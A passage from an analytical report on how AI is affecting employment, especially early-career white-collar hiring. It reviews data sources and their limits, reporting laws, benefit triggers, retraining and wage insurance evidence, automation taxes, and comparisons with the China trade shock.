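| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
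| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap. However, the team used changes before 2020 to measure how sensitive occupations are to rates, and that measure may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes the gap little, so the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology can't fully explain it.

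Researchers disagree more about the role of remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. According to McKinsey, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that remote work accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it played a smaller role in their payroll data.

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the estimate with all three adjustments is too imprecise to rule out zero. Among occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed jobs. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates in general. But a rising tide would produce the same pattern, because AI would be reducing hiring across graduate work, including in the less exposed jobs used for comparison. Data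 on occupations alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing firms that reorganized around AI with similar firms that had not yet done so would be a better test.

More exposed occupations gained about 13 points on less exposed ones early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those 30 points to the end of the pandemic boom, which leaves 17 unexplained. They also note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

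The US Census Bureau has found a similar pattern in official employment records. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) reports that, in most sectors, industries with higher exposure employed and hired fewer early-career workers. The timing fits an immediate fall in hiring after ChatGPT's release, though some trends shifted around the start of the pandemic.

An immediate effect from AI is a little suspicious. Leading models in mid-2023 gave usable answers to only about half of 90-minute tasks, according to MIT FutureTech's fitted line. Few firms had reorganized around them by then. Some employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but the end of the hiring boom probably explains part of the early decline. The widening since 2025 is better evidence of an effect from AI.

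The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points less in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey found faster growth in young people's employment in exposed jobs. Applying the 19% figure to every sector would therefore exaggerate the national loss.

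### Why the national totals look calm

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for change across the whole labor market. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, its researchers report that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They also found no rise in exposure among the unemployed. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, but it had begun changing faster before ChatGPT. McKinsey reports that the Budget Lab has since noted a growing divergence between younger and older graduates, but still found no clear effect of AI on the whole economy.

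These findings are compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI in 2022. If their employment in those jobs had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment in the sample would be at most about 1.2% higher. A difference that small, spread over three and a half years, is easy to miss in the national mix of jobs. The Budget Lab's researchers say their method might miss a small disruption but would detect a very large one.

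Productivity growth is also a poor test for small changes. Economists at the bank RBC think it is too early to say that AI has fundamentally changed the labor market, partly because productivity was recently growing at 0.8% a year, compared with more than 3% when computers and the internet spread. That is evidence against AI replacing workers on a large scale. But if firms produced the same output with 1.2% fewer people after three and a half years, productivity growth would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points a year.

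### The missing white-collar jobs

Comparing employment with its own past trend doesn't require finding an occupation unaffected by AI. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US made this comparison in a November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in US white-collar employment and found about 31.9 million jobs instead of the 33.4 million expected from that trend, a gap of 1.5 million. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

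About 700,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs come from a fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if employment had grown from its April 2023 level to the assumed path. The total depends heavily on that path. Lowering the assumed growth rate since 2019 by 0.1 percentage points a year removes roughly 225,000 missing jobs, and lowering it by 0.7 points removes them all. Starting the line in 2010 would leave out the Great Recession, which would probably make the path steeper and the shortfall larger.

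An aging workforce could have slowed growth even without AI. Aging less easily explains why white-collar employment fell while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, although an older population does need more health workers. The report's researchers also name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible causes.

Unlike a comparison between occupations, this approach would detect a loss that affected all office work equally, but it would also count losses from every other cause. If employment falls further below the path and exposed occupations also keep declining relative to others, AI becomes a more likely explanation. If only the shortfall grows, the cause could be either a rising tide or a general slump in office work.

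### Why missing hires are hard to see

A layoff has a date and affects an identifiable person, who usually applies for benefits and can say what the job was. When an insurer hires five claims clerks instead of ten, nobody knows which five applicants would have got the other jobs. They may become waiters, stay in school or keep looking. If they count as unemployed, government surveys classify them by their last job, and a new graduate may not have had one. The Budget Lab's check on the unemployed could therefore miss them.

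Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the loss of young workers' jobs came through hiring. Young workers were leaving their jobs less often than in 2022, in both more and less exposed occupations, but the gap in hiring rates between these occupations had widened. Layoffs may still matter in some places. The team cites a California study of unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs.

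Fewer resignations can also reduce hiring. If ten of the insurer's 100 clerks usually leave each year but only six leave this year, it needs to hire six instead of ten to stay the same size. Hiring falls by 40% with no change in the work AI does. This hurts young people most because they don't yet have jobs. However, the ADP data show a similar gap for workers aged 18 to 21 and for jobs that don't require a degree, so the timing of graduates' entry into work doesn't fully explain the gap.

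Even a hiring rate can hide a fall in hiring, because it divides hires by current employment. If the insurer shrinks from 100 clerks to 80 and its hires fall from ten to eight, the rate stays at 10%. Tucker found a similar pattern in the official records, where the early-career hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because there were fewer early-career workers. A statistical agency should publish the number of hires alongside the rate.

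### Small samples and late data

Government surveys are too small to follow most occupations closely. Suppose a monthly survey reaches 50,000 workers, roughly as many as the Current Population Survey, which produces the US unemployment rate. An occupation that employs 0.2% of workers would have about 100 people in it. Chance alone could make the occupation's employment appear to rise or fall by about 28% between two months. If a tenth of those people are young, the survey includes only ten young workers, too few to tell whether their employment has fallen by a fifth.

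Averaging over a year reduces the margin of error, but by less than twelve separate samples would, because the survey interviews the same households more than once. If a year of answers is as informative as three independent months, the margin falls to about 16%. An occupation shrinking by 5% a year would then have to shrink for more than three years before the survey could reliably detect it, so a gradual decline takes longer to confirm than a sudden one.

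Larger sources have other gaps. The American Community Survey reaches many more people, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use it only up to 2024 in their August 2026 update. The Census Bureau had also changed its population estimates, which made totals from different years hard to compare. The official records Tucker used cover nearly all private employers but classify people by industry, so they count an insurer's clerks and managers together. ADP's data are available quickly and include occupations, but they overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs.

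New jobs are even harder to track than disappearing ones. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out that jobs created by new technologies can be hard to capture in standard data. The United States last revised its official list of occupations in 2018, so a job that AI has created since then will appear under an older title. The statistics could therefore show a decline in travel agents long before they show the new jobs that replaced them.

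Employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. If states added occupation and linked the records to workers' ages, the result would come close to what Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider ideal, which is frequent data on everyone's employment, with age and occupation. The records would also show when employers were hiring fewer people, without anyone having to guess why.

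### What employers have to report

Lawmakers have mostly tried to get employers to say when AI is responsible for layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that three states now require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs. New York has asked about automation, including AI, on its mass-layoff notices since March 2025. Employers must file those notices only if they have at least 50 full-time workers in the state and cut enough jobs at once, so the insurer that hires five fewer clerks doesn't have to file one.

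New York's legislature has also passed an AI Labor Information Act, which would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce and business practices. In August 2026, its supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

The main federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also report positions they decided not to fill, which makes the bill more useful than a question on a layoff notice. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and if it has not passed by the time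 the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers in both parties want better figures.

All these rules depend on employers knowing why a job disappeared and being willing to say so. A manager who leaves five positions empty may be responding to AI, weak sales and high interest rates all at once. Companies may also credit AI to impress investors, or blame the economy to avoid a backlash.

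Employers' explanations for announced layoffs can be erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 by the end of November, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. They made up 21% of all the cuts it counted in 2026. Giella quotes the firm's Andy Challenger saying that AI returned "in a big way" in November after three quiet months, and that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing it too. AI kept improving during the months when employers cited it less. The count can show which industries have begun to talk about AI, but it can't measure how many jobs AI has eliminated.

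### What would move first

The earliest signs should appear in how often AI's answers need correcting and how long staff spend checking them, both of which an insurer can record. In the earlier example of an $80 task, the firm should stop checking once AI's success rate reaches about 94%. If the survey's trend continues, going from 85% to 94% takes about two and a half years, so a firm that kept records would see the improvement well before any clerk lost work. Outsiders rarely see such records, but a statistical agency could ask a few hundred firms to measure the same tasks every year and then publish the averages.

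Job advertisements would probably change next, because employers can change the skills they ask for before they change how many people they want. Hampole and colleagues found that when a task's exposure to AI rose by one standard deviation, employers' demand for skills related to it fell by 4.5% relative to other skills in their postings. The mix of postings may already be shifting. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

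These changes are small. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of postings, a fall of 8% would leave 18.4%. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because a firm can hire several people from one posting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI may lead employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

Entry-level hiring gives a stronger signal because it magnifies small changes in the number of workers a firm needs. If a firm avoids layoffs:

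percentage fall in hires = percentage fall in staff needed ÷ share of staff who leave each year

If the number of staff needed falls by 5%, hiring halves at the insurer, where 10% leave each year, but drops by only 12.5% at a call center with 40% turnover. Hiring figures therefore show such a fall most clearly in occupations where people stay a long time, provided that the statistics also count resignations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses ADP's records to track employment each month by age and exposure to AI, and presents particular groups of workers as a leading indicator for the wider economy.

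Pay statistics would probably show the change late. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, even as young workers' employment diverged by about 20 points. Starting pay for young recruits wasn't clearly related to exposure either. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which can make up much of the pay in highly exposed jobs. Employers are also often slow to cut salaries and can save money sooner by hiring fewer people, so steady pay is poor evidence that an occupation is safe.

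## When governments should act

Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments still have several years to build institutions that can cope with job losses, and that governments should prepare for change across most text-based work rather than in a few activities.

At the Brookings event in June, Thompson said that if AI gets a little better at an occupation's work each year, officials can look ahead and plan a transition for some of its workers. But a plan for claims clerks, for example, needs jobs for them to move to, and a rising tide puts many of the obvious ones under pressure too. A gradual trend is therefore more useful for timing the help than for choosing the clerks' new jobs.

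### Counting back from the harm

A measure has to begin before the harm it is meant to reduce:

latest start = expected date of harm − time to pass the law − time to set up the program − time for it to work

Suppose a government expects many claims clerks to start losing work in mid-2029. If the survey's trend continued, AI would by then succeed on about 92% of 90-minute tasks. A retraining program might need a year to get through the legislature, a year to hire teachers and design courses, and a year to train its first class. A cash benefit might reach people eight weeks after the government decides to pay it, or a year and eight weeks if the government first has to pass a law. The table gives the latest start date for each and shows what happens if the job losses come two years earlier or later.

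| Job losses begin | Three-year retraining program | Benefit, law already in place | Benefit, law still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Mid-2024 | May 2027 | May 2026 |
| Mid-2029 | Mid-2026 | May 2029 | May 2028 |
| Mid-2031 | Mid-2028 | May 2031 | May 2030 |

A government that has not begun the retraining program by December 2026 is already six months late if the job losses come in 2029, but still has a year and a half to start if they come in 2031. With a law in place, it can wait until a few weeks before the job losses to start the benefit in all three cases. An error of two years is not large for such a forecast. If AI improved at half the pace found in the survey, it would reach 90% success on a 90-minute task more than three years later.

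Forecasts matter most for slow measures such as retraining. To start retraining on time, officials have to predict three years ahead when people will lose work and which jobs will need the trainees. They can pay a benefit on time just by noticing that people are losing work. Federal law requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* (2026). That gives officials enough time to arrange a benefit, but workers need far longer to learn a new trade.

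Even changes to an existing program take time. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a bill U.S. Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October, would give states until January 2028 to meet several new standards for unemployment benefits.

### Acting now, waiting or setting a trigger

People who want governments to act immediately point to how slowly institutions change. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights, cites the pandemic. Its *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) reports that new weekly claims for unemployment benefits jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million in 2020, in a system that was already in poor shape. NELP argues that governments can repair the system without knowing how many jobs AI will displace, or how fast. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) likewise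 calls uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to help.

This argument is strongest for repairs that would be useful anyway. A state needs a benefits office that can handle a surge of claims in any recession, so money spent on one isn't wasted if AI turns out to displace few people. The argument is weaker for large new programs. A state could spend heavily on retraining paralegals who would have kept their jobs, or prepare them for work that AI takes over soon afterward.

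Others doubt that anyone knows enough to design such programs. AEI's *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025) considers numerical estimates of AI's effects on jobs too uncertain to be useful for policy and prefers to plan from broader trends. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* cites economist Larry Summers's quip that forecasters should never put a date and a prediction in the same sentence. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) expects uneven effects, so it recommends targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention. For example, if insurers are cutting clerks while hospitals are hiring, money spent helping the clerks should do more good than the same amount spread over everyone.

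Broad progress in AI doesn't refute the case for targeting help at particular occupations, because firms can adopt AI unevenly even if it improves at everything. But targeting is hard in practice because officials need prompt figures on each occupation, and the government's surveys are too small to supply them. Waiting for better figures also leaves less time for slow measures such as retraining. A government can adapt a retraining program in 2029 only if it has set one up by then.

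Lawmakers can avoid some of this dilemma by passing a law now that triggers spending when a chosen statistic crosses a set level. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting could misallocate money and underpreparing could leave workers without support, and recommends policies that can grow along with AI's effects. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) similarly proposes different policies for different economic scenarios. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends building on unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 states and responds automatically to many kinds of shock. A universal basic income, by contrast, would need new administrative systems and difficult decisions about who qualifies.

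A trigger suits cash benefits well because people would not have to wait a year for legislation. It helps retraining much less, since hiring teachers and training the first class would still take two years. A trigger also works only if the chosen statistic changes when people lose work.

### What the usual triggers would miss

The best-known trigger in the United States is the Sahm rule, which economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 as a way to start payments to households early in a recession. The rule compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest such average in the previous 12 months. A rise of half a percentage point or more signals a recession.

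Extended unemployment benefits have had triggers since 1970. Most states normally pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. In states that have adopted one optional trigger, people can get up to 13 more weeks when the state's unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 10% above the rate for the same months in either of the previous two years. Another trigger uses only the number of people already claiming benefits.

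Suppose AI raises unemployment by 0.4 percentage points a year, starting from 4.5%. The Sahm rule would never trigger, because the rise over any 12 months would stay below half a point. Extended benefits would start after five years, when the rate reached 6.5%. Wyden's bill would let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). That would take ten years. The national rate has been as high as 8.5% in only four periods since the Second World War.

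The existing extended benefits could stop while unemployment was still rising. Once a state's rate passed 8.8%, it would be less than 10% above its level two years earlier, so the state would no longer qualify. Congress faced a similar problem after the 2008 recession and temporarily let states compare their rates with those of three years earlier.

The recent weakness in white-collar hiring would be even harder to detect. The Burning Glass Institute estimates a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, about 0.9% of the US labor force. Spread over the three and a half years since April 2023, that would add only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to the unemployment rate, even if everyone who missed out on a job counted as unemployed. Many would not, and graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim regular unemployment benefits, so the trigger based on claims would miss them too.

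Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues more broadly that the system's designers planned for temporary job losses and downturns, not long structural changes. A trigger for slow change would need to compare unemployment over a longer period. If unemployment rose 0.4 points a year, as in the example, a rule that required a one-point rise from the lowest level of the past three years would respond after two and a half years. Officials could also track the share of young people with jobs. This measure would reflect those who had stopped looking for work, but it would also fall if more young people chose to study.

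### False alarms and late starts

A more sensitive trigger responds sooner but gives more false alarms. The Sahm rule gave one in July 2024, after unemployment had risen by just over half a percentage point. No recession followed. Sahm had proposed automatic payments worth about 0.7% of GDP in the first year. If Congress had adopted her plan, the government would have paid out roughly $200 billion because of the false alarm.

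How much evidence a government should require depends on what each mistake costs. It should act when:

probability of serious job losses > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a late start)

If a false alarm wastes $10 billion and a late start causes $40 billion of avoidable harm, the government should act once it thinks serious losses are more than 20% likely. If the false alarm also costs $40 billion, it should wait until the probability is above 50%.

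Longer unemployment benefits should have an early trigger because a false alarm does fairly little harm. The money goes only to people who are out of work, and the government can stop extending benefits when conditions improve. Some people may take longer to accept a job, a real but limited drawback. Governments should have stronger evidence before they send payments to every household or impose a tax that could discourage firms from adopting useful technology. A law with one trigger for all three policies would start some of them too late or others too early.

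### How well retraining and wage insurance work

Starting a retraining program on time helps only if the program works. Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* finds little evidence that US public retraining programs since the 1930s have worked. In a large randomized study of the Workforce Investment Act, once the main federal training law, the research firm Mathematica followed job seekers in 28 areas. After 30 months, those who could get money for training earned no more than those who had received only personal help with finding work.

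David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber found more encouraging results when they combined more than 200 evaluations from many countries in *What Works?* (2018). Training raised participants' employment rate by about 2 percentage points in the first year after the program and by nearly 7 points in the second. In the earlier example, a program that trained its first class by mid-2029 might therefore do little for employment until 2030 or 2031.

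Some US programs train people for particular industries, choose applicants carefully and work closely with employers. In randomized trials that Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), such programs raised earnings by more than 10%, and sometimes by more than 30%. But the trainees were mostly low-wage workers moving into better-paid jobs, whereas a displaced paralegal may have to take a pay cut. Screening may also explain part of the programs' success, and it would be hard to maintain in a national program for everyone who loses a job. Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends trying several kinds of training rather than relying on one. That seems right given how much the results vary, and small trials could begin now.

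The closest US precedent for helping workers displaced by AI is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which provided income support and paid for training for people who lost their jobs to imports. Mathematica matched participants with similar workers who had claimed only unemployment benefits. Four years after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group.

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman found a more favorable result. Some investigators who decided applications were more lenient than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on luck, and Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get it. Those who got help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. This comparison is more convincing than one based on who chose to retrain, because people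 who choose long retraining may have worse prospects to begin with. His study also covers a longer period, which gives the training time to pay off. But the yearly gain had faded to nothing by the end of the ten years, and it could fade sooner if AI keeps improving at the work people retrain for.

Wage insurance helps people who accept a lower-paid job. Under the trade program, workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk whose salary fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would get the full amount. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years and added about $18,000 to earnings over four years. They estimate that the program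 paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits.

A Canadian experiment with wage insurance in the 1990s was less encouraging, finding only small effects on employment. Still, a government could expand wage insurance faster than retraining, because it doesn't require teachers or forecasts of which skills will be in demand. Litan (2026) details a related plan and its costs in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. But wage insurance replaces part of an old salary, so it doesn't help graduates who never got a first job.

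### Slowing adoption while workers adjust

If helping workers takes years, a government could instead try to slow the change. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) recommends "brakes" on labor automation to gain time without discouraging AI use in general. It notes that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed a robot tax for this purpose nearly a decade ago.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models why the speed of job losses could matter even if the total number is the same. Retraining programs have limited places. Suppose 100,000 clerks lose their jobs and colleges can train 20,000 a year. If the losses take five years, every clerk can start training right away. If they take two, 60,000 are still waiting at the end of the second year, and some would wait three more years. In the model, people who wait too long leave the labor force for good. A government can prevent this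 by slowing adoption or adding training places, so the result also supports building training capacity early.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) estimates how large a tax to slow the adoption of a new technology should be. In the model, the technology can do certain jobs at a cost that falls over time, which lowers wages in those jobs. Everyone eventually gains from cheaper production, but workers need time to find or train for other jobs, and many lose income meanwhile. A tax on the technology supports wages in the affected jobs, and the government lowers it as workers leave those jobs.

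The time this takes depends on how fast people move:

share still in the affected jobs after *t* years = e^(−rate of leaving × *t*)

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of US workers in routine jobs left those jobs each year. At that rate, 76% would still be there after ten years, compared with 14% if 20% left each year. They calculate that these workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. The best policy would have been a 7.5% to 10% tax on automation technology from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 in the version with the fastest phase-out. The tax would have removed the affected workers' overall loss, worth 1% to 3% of their welfare.

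Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Displaced workers find new jobs slowly and can't borrow much while they look. Firms pay for automation now to save money later, but they ignore that their former workers need money most in the meantime, so they automate faster than is efficient. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should slow automation considerably, even if it doesn't care about inequality. Better access to credit or generous temporary benefits would weaken this argument, because displaced workers wouldn't have to cut their spending as much.

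*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds that displaced workers are also customers. If a firm automates a task and its former workers then spend $10 less at each of ten firms, including that one, the firm bears only $10 of the $100 in lost sales. The paper's tax would charge it the other $90. This argument assumes that other customers, such as the firm's shareholders or buyers who benefit from lower prices, don't replace the lost spending.

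These models give some support to a temporary tax on firms' use of AI, but none to slowing AI research to protect jobs. Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slower technological progress in either their automation or their trade example. Unlike slower progress, a tax raises money for the government to share out. It can also end once people have moved to other jobs, while slower progress leaves everyone with less productive technology.

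Their case for the tax also depends on the government being unable to direct help to people according to the job they lost. If it could, paying them directly would be better, because firms could keep using the cheapest way to produce. Better records of people's occupations would therefore weaken the case for the tax.

The recommended rate would be hard to apply to language models. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the machine costs about as much as the worker it competes with, so a 10% tax matters. In the earlier example, AI costs $1 on a task that costs $80 in labor. A 10% tax would add ten cents and leave the checked threshold at about 26%. Adding $8, a tenth of the labor cost, would take an 800% tax. Taxing the work that AI replaces would solve this, but *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) points out that economists don't yet have a good way to measure the machine's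 share when people and machines work together. If AI drafts a report and a lawyer rewrites half of it, a tax office would struggle to determine how much of the lawyer's work the AI had replaced.

The timing of a tax is just as contested. The same paper describes a model in which governments should subsidize automation when it is new and tax it later, once machines are cheap and inequality is rising. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when office workers begin to consider manual jobs. Statisticians could watch for this by tracking what people do after they leave office work. A country that taxes AI when others don't also risks losing business to foreign competitors, and with it some of the jobs the tax was meant to protect.

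A rising tide makes the value of delaying automation less certain. If clerks can become nurses, a delay gives more of them time to qualify. But if most clerks can move only to other office jobs that AI will soon do too, a delay postpones their loss of income without giving them a better alternative.

### Comparing AI with the China shock

Much of economists' worry about acting too late comes from the "China shock," the loss of US manufacturing jobs as imports from China grew in the 1990s and 2000s. Economists had expected trade with low-wage countries to have only modest effects, according to *Places versus People* (2026). Equitable Growth's *China trade shock* (2025) puts the loss at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs over seven years, which was small for the country as a whole but severe in towns that made the same goods China was exporting.

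The damage lasted long after import growth leveled off in 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the areas most exposed to imports still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. The number of jobs in those areas did recover, but mainly through people who had been too young to work when the shock came. For many of the original workers, help ten years later would have come too late.

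AI's effects on jobs should be much less geographically concentrated than those of Chinese imports. *AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group think tank, compares exposure across local labor markets. The ten markets most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have 1.2 times the average.

| | China shock | AI |
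|---|---|---|
| Share of US workers highly exposed | about 5% | under 1% to 27%, depending on the definition |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed areas, relative to the average | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Typical education of highly exposed workers | High school or less | Bachelor's degree or more |

EIG argues that AI is unlikely to repeat the damage done by import competition. Low-wage workers in the industries hardest hit by imports lost about 1.2 years' worth of earnings over 16 years, but the best-paid third lost almost nothing, partly because they moved to other firms and industries. Workers exposed to AI are better educated and better paid. If job losses are spread across the country, the Federal Reserve can also respond by cutting interest rates, which does little when the losses are concentrated in a few towns.

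This is reassuring for many mid-career workers, but only if they have other jobs to move to. The better-paid factory workers could move to industries that didn't compete with China, and 82% of Americans worked in industries with no measured exposure. A rising tide leaves office workers fewer unexposed industries to move to. Lower interest rates can encourage firms to expand, but firms may meet the extra demand with AI instead of new staff. EIG accepts that its conclusion would not hold if AI displaced far more people than it expects, or displaced them much faster.

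Sending aid to particular towns made sense for the China shock, but most of the people who lose work to AI will live in places that are doing fairly well, so help has to go to individuals, wherever they live. There will be exceptions. Thompson worries about cities that depend on a single service, such as answering customers' calls, and thinks the greatest danger is in countries that have built whole industries on such work.

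Lehr and Restrepo's estimates show the same difference in how much each affected worker loses. Chinese imports reduced affected workers' welfare by 9.5% to 12%, but these workers made up only 1.6% of the workforce. The automation of routine jobs reduced each affected worker's welfare by much less. Small losses spread across many people are harder to see and attract less political attention, even if the total is large.

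OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* argues that workers who lose their jobs to AI should get at least what trade-displaced workers got. But the trade program required workers to show that imports had contributed to their job loss, and showing this for AI would be much harder. In The New Bazaar's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), Adam Ozimek, EIG's chief economist, says a safety net should cover people regardless of why they lost their jobs. He also argues that governments should make places more resilient before a shock, because compensating people afterward comes too late.

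### Proposals in the United States and elsewhere

Most of Wyden's bill would apply whatever the cause of a job loss. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, and it would raise weekly payments to at least 75% of a person's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to the state's maximum. That maximum would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. In a state where the average is $1,200 a week, someone who had earned $900 would get $675. Someone who had earned $1,500 could be limited to $800, or 53% of their pay, so well-paid office workers would still face a large drop in income.

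The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people the ordinary system doesn't cover, such as gig workers, and "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after AI displaces them, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The allowance could matter most in a rising tide, if graduates who have never worked can qualify. The transition wages again raise the problem of proving that AI caused the job loss. Wyden has also drafted a tax on data centers to help pay for worker support.

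In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. It would set up a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI, according to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes supporters including the technologist Jason Goldman, who says policy on internet platforms arrived years after the consequences did. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill, and both face the same January deadline as the federal reporting bill.

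For the long run, Thompson is more open to guaranteeing people wealth than income, for example through a public fund that owns shares in companies. He fears that if most income goes to the owners of AI, they could also gain the political power to cut monthly payments that only a law protects.

The European Union already has a program triggered by large job losses, the Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps countries pay for retraining and job-search support. Since 2021, it has covered losses from any major restructuring, including automation. A country can normally apply when one company and its suppliers lay off at least 200 workers within four months, or when smaller firms in one industry and region do so within six months. In 2025, the European Commission proposed letting the fund help workers who are about to lose their jobs, which would give them more time to retrain, but a slow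 fall in hiring would still not meet the threshold.

Singapore's scheme needs no such threshold. Since April 2025, it has paid people who lose their jobs involuntarily, for any reason, up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. They qualify only if they had earned S$5,000 a month or less, which leaves out many of the professionals whose work AI can do. Singapore could raise that limit within weeks if more of these professionals lost their jobs, because the offices and payment systems are already running.
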